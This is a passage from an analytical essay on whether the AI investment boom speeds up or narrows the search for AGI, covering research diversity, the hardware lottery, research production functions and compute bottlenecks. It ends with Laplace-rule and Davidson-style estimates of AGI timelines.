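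AI models that do research might crowd together even more than people, because thousands of automated researchers could be copies of a few models with the same favourite ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of this risk, but adds that it will take more research to learn whether AI scientists systematically prefer certain ideas. Identical searchers can still explore widely if they follow the right rule, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out. The paper uses a standard problem in which a gambler must choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. One good rule, called UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest value of

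average result so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of trials of all options and n is the number of trials of this one. Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and the gambler has made 1,000 trials. An option with 900 trials gets a bonus of 0.12, and an option with only ten gets 1.18, so the rule returns to the neglected option even if its results were poor. A laboratory could give its automated researchers a rule like this. It may not want to, since the incentives in Acemoglu's model apply to whoever pays for the compute.

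### Did OpenAI delay AGI?

The boldest claim that a boom narrows the search comes from François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, a set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending open publication of frontier research and for starting the excitement about LLMs, which he considered an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He thought progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016 because researchers, though far fewer, explored more directions.

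Chollet's estimate of a 5 to 10 year delay is hard to defend. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early LLM that drew wide attention, in 2020. Even if all other useful research had stopped then, the loss by June 2024 would have been four years, so the rest of his estimate must be delay that he expected later. He also gave no evidence that the number of people exploring other directions had fallen, rather than just their share.

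The later history of Chollet's own test is also evidence against his view. He said that ARC required new ideas, and Mike Knoop, who launched a prize with him for solving it, expected that to take years. Two years later, "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported a score of 97.5% on the original test, well above the 85% the prize required. Chollet was arguably right that a new idea was necessary, because models had meanwhile learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. But that idea came from within the LLM boom, and OpenAI was among the first to use it.

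His complaint about secrecy is better founded. Knoop noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contained no technical detail, although the transformer had come from openly published research. Chollet added that the big laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing. When a laboratory hides a failure, its competitors are likely to spend money repeating it. Outsiders also can't combine a hidden success with other ideas. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said he had many opinions about how machines might learn as people do, but couldn't discuss them freely.

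Secrecy may also make the search slightly more diverse, since companies that cannot see each other's work cannot all copy the current winner. This probably doesn't make up for the duplication, because the companies start from the same published methods and hire from the same pool of people.

### The hardware lottery

Money also affects which ideas look good, because most of it buys chips that suit some designs better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

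Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how much each number in a network contributed to an error. But the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle instructions largely one after another, while a neural network needs many simple multiplications done at the same time. Some researchers asked for suitable machines in the early 1980s, but the few that companies built were too expensive without a mass market. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), made for video games, did this arithmetic very well. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

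Another good idea may now be in the position neural networks were in then. Hooker's candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognize rotated objects and how their parts fit together. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. When Hooker wrote, designing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million, and a chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for the models customers already run, and each generation of chips can increase the leading approach's advantage.

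How serious this is depends on how much AGI will differ from current systems. Most proposed successors to LLMs are still neural networks and rely heavily on the multiplications that AI chips do well. The data centers built during the boom would therefore be useful for them too, as would much of the software for training networks across thousands of chips. The training data would be less reusable, because a huge collection of text is of little use to a system that learns from video or its own experience. A design that replaced deep learning, or combined it with explicit rules and symbols, might gain little from the new chips.

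GPUs give some reason for optimism, because their makers did not know they were building hardware for deep learning. AI models that write code may also make it easier to adapt an unusual design to existing chips. Hooker grants that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good.

### Measuring the diversity of AI research

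Klinger and colleagues looked for narrowing in AI research on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. They collected 1.84 million papers up to August 2020, picked out those on AI and used the wording of the abstracts to sort them into more than 550 topics. They measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. This does not fit well with Chollet's memory of 2015 and 2016 as unusually open years, although the data end before the LLM boom he was complaining about.

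The number of papers grew very quickly in the same period, with about 60% of all the AI papers in the collection dating from after 2018. If diversity stayed flat during this growth, most minority topics must have gained papers every year, even though topics related to older, symbolic AI lost some of their share. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures like theirs may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field.

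They also compared papers that had at least one author from a company with the rest. In samples of equal size, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. This result weakened when they compared 188 individual organizations and allowed for how much each one published. The gap between companies and other organizations was more than twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, in only 5 of 18 versions of that analysis. Some of the organizations with the narrowest research were famous American universities, such as Stanford and MIT. Company papers received about twice as many citations on average, so companies' narrower interests may influence other researchers.

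Newer measurements cover the LLM boom, and most of them point to concentration:

- *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted journal and conference papers on AI into 150 topics. Inequality among the topics fell until around 2012 and then rose. This conflicts with the finding that diversity grew between 2012 and 2017, perhaps because the two studies used different collections of papers.
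- *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers on LLMs at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. There were 5 in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences it examined, LLMs overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic in 2024.
- Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, found LLMs changing the choice of topics across 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024.
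- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of papers differs within a field. Diversity has stayed flat in physics and mathematics since 2022, while computer science is coalescing around deep learning and generative AI. An apparent decline in the health and life sciences shrank a lot after the removal of 105 stock phrases, so changes in writing style can look like changes in subject.

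None of these studies measures the variety of architectures, which is what matters for the search. Using an LLM to summarize contracts and trying to replace the transformer could both count as LLM research. A new paper on medical scans makes the field more diverse without exploring another route to AGI. A better measure would be the number of distinct architectures that researchers are seriously testing, but laboratories keep much of that work secret.

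### Large fields and hasty work

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a field can produce plenty of unusual ideas and still fail to notice them if it publishes too many papers. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which puts very unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas also arrive so quickly that competition for attention keeps any of them from spreading through the field.

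They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it is 0.74, so the ranking changes less. They also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. The table shows how many papers in each field reach the top 5% for disruption. The last column is their percentage multiplied by the size of the field.

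| Papers published in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

When the number of papers grows tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, the number of highly disruptive papers still grows, but only by a factor of about 1.7. This is close to the doubling in the invented example of the 100 researchers.

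A field's size may not be what narrows its search. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, discuss the possibility that small fields try many directions until they find a fruitful one, and then grow as a result. Field size still had an effect after they controlled for time, but they could not rule this explanation out. It fits AI rather well, since deep learning began to work before it attracted large numbers of researchers. If the explanation is right, researchers concentrate on one approach because it works, and forcing them to spread out could slow progress.

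AI also has an advantage over many other sciences. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the paper's argument plausible but makes an exception for advances that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. A new architecture that clearly beats the transformer on a few chips would probably attract attention within weeks. An idea that only works at large scale, or that doesn't improve benchmark scores, could go unnoticed for much longer.

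Competition can also make researchers careless. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public data bank that scores their quality objectively. They estimated how promising each protein looked beforehand, and found that proteins at the 90th percentile were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the more promising proteins over two months sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that it was caused by racing rather than by the difficulty of the proteins.

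Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but Hill and Stein estimate that doing so has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. AI research may not recover from hasty work so easily. A biologist who sees a blurry protein structure knows that a sharper one exists. When a laboratory briefly tests a new architecture and gets poor results, it can't easily tell whether the idea or the test was bad. If it then moves on without publishing, researchers may wrongly dismiss a good idea for years.

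### If scaling stalls

Scott Alexander's view implies that narrowing the search does little harm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that laboratories avoid risky new paradigms because LLMs still improve with scale. If that stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried proposals they already had. He expects that one of these would work and scaling would continue from where it left off.

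He names none of these proposals, and his timetable depends on how developed they are. To be usable within months, a proposal would need at least a small working version, some evidence that it improves with more compute, and software that runs it efficiently on existing chips. Capsule networks have a working version but ran badly on the chips that laboratories own. Startups pursuing world models or learning from experience probably have designs that are easier to run, but outsiders would need to see those designs improve with more compute before calling them ready.

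Laboratories may have neglected learning on the job for commercial reasons. They release new models every few months, and a customer whose copy had learned the work of an office might have to start again with each new version. If new versions stopped being much better, a model that kept learning would become more valuable, and laboratories would have a reason to move many researchers to the problem. Some sceptics think this would fail. They argue that further training cannot turn a system that mainly learned by imitating text into a continual learner, which would need a different design from the start. If they are right, laboratories know what they want to build but do not yet have a method for building it.

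The history of neural networks partly supports Alexander. The right proposal already existed, and once researchers had GPUs and suitable software, it took them only a few years to show what it could do. But it had existed for decades, and most of the field had not recognized it as the right one. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who hoped his own work would one day become useful, as backpropagation had, but thought it "might take another couple decades".

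Sutskever thinks the change of direction is already happening. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. If he is right, laboratories will look at alternatives without waiting for scaling to stall. But his forecast of another age of research also suggests that he does not think a finished replacement already exists.

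Alexander's timetable also requires laboratories to have enough money for large experiments after a stall. The bad results that made them look for alternatives could also frighten their investors, and laboratories would then have to test unfamiliar designs while cutting costs. A gradual slowdown would be easier to manage, since laboratories could move people and compute to other approaches while LLMs still brought in revenue.

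## How much faster more researchers can search

A laboratory that puts ten times as many people on a problem should not expect to solve it in a tenth of the time. Economists describe the shortfall with a research production function, a formula that relates the effort in a field to the knowledge that comes out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the usual notation it is

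new knowledge per year = δ L^λ A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of knowledge they start from. The constant δ (delta) sets the units and allows for some fields being more productive than others.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much effort researchers waste by working at the same time. If λ is 1, they waste nothing, and doubling their number doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, the rate grows with the square root of their number, so twice as many researchers raise it by 41%, ten times as many make it 3.16 times as high, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many. Some of the waste is duplication, as when two teams unknowingly run the same experiment. Some comes from waiting, since nobody can follow up a result that does not exist yet. An employer who hires many people may also have to accept less able ones. The crowded newcomers in the last section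 behave as if λ were about 0.55, since increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of directions they cover only from 20 to 70.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier by providing tools and methods, or harder by leaving only the hard problems unsolved. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers improves a technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers improves it by a smaller percentage each year, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Halving the number of researchers would immediately eliminate a lot of duplicated work, but it would not make the remaining problems easier.

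Only λ determines how much a boom speeds up the search. Suppose AGI requires ten times as much knowledge as the field has now, and today's researchers are adding to it at a rate of half the present stock per year. The formula then gives these waiting times:

| φ | Years with today's researchers | Years with ten times as many (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 18 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 99 | 31 |

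The larger workforce cuts the wait by the same factor, 3.16, in every row. A low φ makes the remaining search longer, while λ affects the search rate. If ideas are getting harder to find, we should expect a long wait with or without a boom, but it doesn't follow that a boom would achieve little. The boom saves the most years when φ is lowest.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

Some parts of research take the same time however many people work on them. Suppose these parts make up 40% of the original search time and the field again gets ten times as many researchers, with λ at 0.5. The other 60% shrinks to 19% of the original time, so the whole search takes 59% as long and is only 1.7 times as fast. A 12-year search would take about seven years, compared with less than four if every part sped up by a factor of 3.16. Even with unlimited researchers, this search could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

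The clearest example in AI is the training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a run can take three months or more, which could limit how fast research goes. They say developers can get around this by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. They add that nobody knows how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such processes slow research. The 40% above is therefore only an illustration.

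Training runs may slow the search for a new architecture less at first, because a small trial can finish in hours or days. Understanding the results is more likely to be the slow part, since a researcher may need months to work out why an experiment failed, and the next good idea may depend on the answer. Hiring more researchers helps if several people can look for the answer independently. People who expect a long wait tend to assume that each problem depends on the one before, in which case hiring helps much less.

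### Estimates of λ and φ

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, reanalysed their data on the American economy. Bloom's group measured knowledge by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labor and capital cannot account for. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated φ at about −2.1. At that value, each time productivity doubles, a further 1% improvement takes almost nine times as many researchers as before.

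But λ = 1 was an assumption, and Erdil and colleagues could not estimate λ precisely from the data. Researchers and productivity had both risen so steadily that nobody could separate the effect of more people from the effect of more knowledge. The 67 years of figures contained about as much information about λ as three independent observations. The best fit put λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. They could not rule out a λ of zero, at which additional researchers contribute nothing. So the most famous study of research productivity offers almost no guidance on how much a hiring boom would speed up research.

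Most studies instead report a ratio called the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The value r is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it roughly by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives 0.27 for the American data. But fields with the same r can respond to a boom very differently. For example, r is 1 when λ = 1 and φ = 0, and also when λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8. Ten times the researchers work ten times as fast in the first case, but only 1.6 times as fast in the second.

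Computer chess provides the best data for separating the exponents. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the effort, and measured knowledge by how little computing the program needed to play at a given strength. For 2013 to 2024, they found a λ of 0.39, a φ of 0.52 and an r of 0.83. Ten times as many tests would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. The errors in these estimates are fairly small, but effort here means tests rather than people. Developers may also test more when they think improvements are within reach, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing would come from those better prospects.

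For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject:

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
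| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

With so little data, the results depend heavily on what the statistician assumes beforehand. The 90% range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Taken literally, this means ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of between two and a million.

The vision estimate is also the starting point for Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought. They wanted to know whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI systems had taken over the research, which requires an r above 1. They adjusted the original 1.4 in five steps:

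- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a laboratory train a more capable model.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training.
- They lowered it to 3, because in their scenario the compute for experiments stops growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that each new scale of hardware had offered.
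- They lowered it to 1.2, because returns should fall as software approaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden then set a range from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment has a reason, but several of the sizes are guesses, and the final median is so close to 1 that a small change in any of them would reverse the answer. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Chan and colleagues cite later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates are a little more optimistic but also very uncertain.

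Davidson and Houlden's median assumption for λ, 0.6, is the more useful number in their paper for estimating the effect of a hiring boom, and is somewhat higher than the chess estimate. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that combined many estimates from other fields and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding effort. A λ of about 0.5 therefore seems a reasonable working figure, though nobody has measured it for AI laboratories. Readers can check it against their intuition by imagining that nine out of ten AI researchers quit. Chan and colleagues think progress would then slow dramatically. It would fall to 32% of its present rate if λ were 0.5, and to 56% if λ were 0.25.

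### Better versions of known methods

All of the software estimates measure efficiency, which improves when a program reaches the same result with less computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. People working on efficiency know what result they are trying to match and can build on earlier improvements, but someone looking for a new architecture may have no results to show until the new design outperforms the old one.

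The choice of period makes this worse, because the computer vision estimate starts in 2012, when deep networks had just proved effective at recognizing images, and counts only authors who wrote about deep learning. It covers the productive years after the discovery and leaves out the decades in which a few people worked on neural networks with little success. An estimate made in 2010 from data starting in the late 1980s would have shown years of effort with almost no gain, and anyone relying on it would have been too pessimistic about the next ten years.

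Stockfish's design changed in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to use a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, and they deliberately included 2020 in the data they fitted. When they left it out, the fitted model predicted almost no jumps. Even with 2020 included, jumps of that size were rare in their simulations. A forecaster in 2019 with years of detailed records could not have seen the change coming. Developers of programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had invented this kind of network, so the count of chess tests also leaves out much of the work behind the network.

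Growth in hardware can also make researchers look more productive than they are. Epoch's data on image recognition show efficiency doubling every nine months. OpenAI, which measured progress at one fixed level of performance, found a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden suspect that part of the difference comes from methods that help only on bigger machines, in which case the faster rate partly reflects spending on hardware.

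None of this shows whether λ is higher or lower in a search for new architectures. It could be higher because small teams can try very different designs without waiting for each other, or lower if most newcomers have the same few ideas. Whatever λ is, the formula should count only researchers who are looking in the right area. In the last section's example, a tenfold boom only doubled the number of people working outside the leading approach. If λ is 0.5, their search would go 1.4 times as fast, less than half the speedup calculated from the total headcount.

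### When researchers have to wait for compute

An AI researcher without chips can't do much to test an idea. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace the number of researchers in the formula with a mixture of researchers and compute. The benefit of adding researchers then depends on how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, additional people can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

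Suppose people and compute have equal weight, and a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers without buying any chips. If σ is 2.58, its research effort rises 4.6 times. If σ is 1, effort rises 3.2 times, and if σ is 0, it does not rise. Duplicated work then reduces any gain.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI labs responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. In response, a company that can easily substitute compute for employees should buy far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should change little. Their data had 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggested that labs could easily substitute compute for people.

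Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. These models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this measure σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero implies that more researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

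The data are too weak to decide between these results. Laboratories did not publish how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The fraction itself does not affect σ, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The estimate based on large experiments is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant fraction implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on compute mixed. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could clear up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model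 but acknowledges that this compute could hold up progress.

For a new architecture, the main bottleneck probably shifts from good ideas to compute as the work advances. Early on, researchers can notice that a design is promising with a small experiment, as the inventors of the transformer did. Later they have to show that the design still works when it is much larger. With transformers, scaling laws often let researchers predict the result of a large run from runs a thousandth of the size, so they can try a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-sized test. A new design has no established scaling law, so its supporters need a lot of compute to find one by training larger and larger versions before they can convince anyone else to use the method.

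Forecasters handle this limit in different ways. Davidson and Houlden give people and compute equal weight and set σ at 1. Under these assumptions, with the same compute, ten times as many researchers would double the speed of software progress, and thirty times as many would make it 2.8 times as fast. Making the original researchers think thirty times as fast would speed it up more, by 5.5 times, because faster thinking doesn't duplicate work. In a boom, labs can hire more people but cannot make them think faster, unless AI systems do the research.

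There is some evidence that this is too pessimistic. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasters asked AI researchers how having only a tenth of their compute would affect their progress. The researchers guessed that it would be 40% slower, while equal weights imply 68%. Few people at large laboratories have recently been in that situation, but the guesses suggest that researchers can adapt to a shortage of compute.

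*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the same group, gives more weight to the kind of work people do. It distinguishes coding, which determines how quickly a laboratory can set up an experiment, from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps a lot at first, but once experiments are waiting for chips, more code only lengthens the queue. Better taste still increases what the laboratory learns from each experiment. A boom can therefore reach the compute limit sooner if it mainly attracts programmers, who are easier to train and recruit than people with a record of picking the right experiments.

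Such forecasts depend heavily on how they model research speed. The new model put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous one, mostly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. Changes to the model moved the date more than new evidence about AI did. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, thinks that a laboratory with plenty of labor could turn to research that needs less compute. Early work on new architectures might be an example. The model leaves out this possibility.

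The present boom is not leaving researchers short of chips overall. Anthropic's figures showed that its spending on compute has grown faster than its staff. But if the largest models grow as fast as the compute for research, the number of full-sized experiments a laboratory can run stays the same. It could then have far more compute per person than in 2020 and still test only a few new designs at full size.

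### From discovery to a working system

Money should speed up the development of a promising design more reliably than the search for one. Once developers have the design, they know what to build, can order the machines for it, can divide much of the work among teams, and can see whether each larger version improves. But money spent on the search may go entirely to researchers pursuing approaches that won't lead to such a design.

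The usual example is Scott Alexander's, the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, each much larger than the one before. A company that already owned enough chips could have moved through these sizes faster, but it would still have had to learn how to train such large models and how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

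A thought experiment about 2018 supports a similar conclusion over a slightly longer period. Someone that year might have pointed to a method that existed in only a paper or two and had few followers, and predicted that within seven years companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, researchers would have written about 40,000 papers on it, and it would do well in university exams and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most listeners would have called this absurd, but it is roughly what happened with language models. People who are sure that an unknown architecture would need decades to become AGI should therefore explain why it could not develop as fast.

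The story is a fair warning against overconfidence but a weak basis for a forecast, because it picks the most successful method of its time and starts measuring shortly before that method succeeded. Backpropagation dates from 1970, but deep networks didn't win over image recognition researchers until 2012, 42 years later. The transformer was also less obscure than the story suggests, since it came from Google, and both Google and OpenAI built important language models on it within about a year. Nor do LLMs show that a method can reach AGI in seven years. If they lead to AGI two to seven years after the story ends, the whole path will have taken nine to fourteen years, and if they never do, they aren't an example of a method that reached AGI.

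Alexander's better argument for expecting a shorter delay next time is that the large computers now exist. In 2018 developers had far fewer chips and less mature software for spreading a training run over many machines, storing intermediate results and recovering from failures. Most of the improvements since then would help with any large computation.

The number of chips the new design would need is much harder to guess. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. Developers had trained language models with more than that by 2022, so a design that learned as efficiently as a person could start on existing machines. Davidson and Houlden assume that an AI able to do all AI research would take 10^28 calculations, 10,000 times as many. Developers would then have to wait for larger or faster data centers.

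Suppose that without a boom, finding the design would take 12 years and developing it into AGI another five. The 1.7-fold speedup from the earlier example would shorten the search to about seven years. If existing data centers also cut development to two years, AGI would arrive after about nine years rather than 17. If all the newcomers work on the wrong approach, the search would still take 12 years, but the data centers would save three years of development, so AGI would arrive after 14.

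Those three years also depend on the design continuing to work as it is scaled up. Four successive training runs of three months each take a year, even if the chips are ready and every run succeeds. If the design stops improving at the third size, its developers have to find out why. They are then searching again, and it is uncertain how much adding researchers would help.

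## Estimating what remains from the failures so far

Researchers have tried to build AGI for seventy years without success, which suggests that it is not easy to build. Forecasters can use probability theory to turn this record into an estimate of how much of the search remains, but the estimate depends heavily on what they believed before the first failure.

### Laplace's rule

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. We can treat each year since then as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

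To see why, mark a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and let p be its distance from the left end. Each trial drops another random point on the line and succeeds if that point lands to the left of the mark, which happens with probability p. After n failures, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The next point is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new order, and the trial succeeds only if it takes the leftmost place.

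By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If that year failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to the end of 2036 would fail was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this calculation for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is far too optimistic. (By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.) In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever finish in their first year, and an estimate that starts out that optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

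The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. The figure for 2036 stays close to 20% with any of these lengths, but it comes from the same unreasonable starting point.

### Davidson's repair

Laplace's starting point amounts to pretending that we have already seen two trials, one success and one failure. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds many more imaginary failures. If he thinks the first real trial has a chance of 1/X, he imagines one success in X trials. After n real failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(X + n), and Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. When we multiply the chances of failure for m further trials, nearly everything cancels, as it did above, and the result is

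chance of success within m more trials = m / (X + n + m − 1)

His preferred X is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

He calls 1/X the first-trial probability. It is easy to confuse with the result, the chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which would actually make the chance of AGI by 2036 about 15%.

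The number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to the starting estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 a year and 100 years of failure follow. With one virtual success it falls to 1/200, with half a success to 1/300, and with ten only to 1/110. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too little with ten, because a century of failure should matter to someone who expected about one success a century. He prefers values between a half and one, and the choice within that range makes very little difference to his results for a given year.

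Choosing X is much harder. He looks for groups of past projects that resemble the attempt to build AGI and asks how often they succeed. The formula gives the last column of this table.

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | An optimistic reading of the record of science and engineering: a 50% chance within 50 years | 12% |
| 1/130, as an upper limit | How often a technology has transformed work and society, assuming it has happened twice | 7.7% |
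| 1/170 | How often mathematicians settle a well-known conjecture in a given year | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | A cautious reading of the record of science and engineering: a 25% chance within 100 years | 4.2% |
| 1/3000 | About the lowest value he considers defensible | 0.5% |

He admits that none of these comparisons is very good. The record of science and engineering is the most relevant, but he drew it from 11 projects that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, and left out those that failed. The figures for mathematics are the most reliable, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably have given a much larger X.

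With an X of 300, the failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364, while under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. In this model, the failures are a good reason to reject a very high chance of AGI soon. They cannot justify a very low one, although people often say that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have thought, before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would probably take many centuries.

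The formula also implies that the chance of success reaches 50% after X + n − 1 more trials. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the median remaining wait will be 369 years with Davidson's X of 300 and 71 years under Laplace's rule. The chance of getting AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 will then be 2.6% with Davidson's X and 12% under Laplace's rule. The average wait is infinite in both cases, because the chance of a very long search shrinks so slowly.

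### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI since the field began, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

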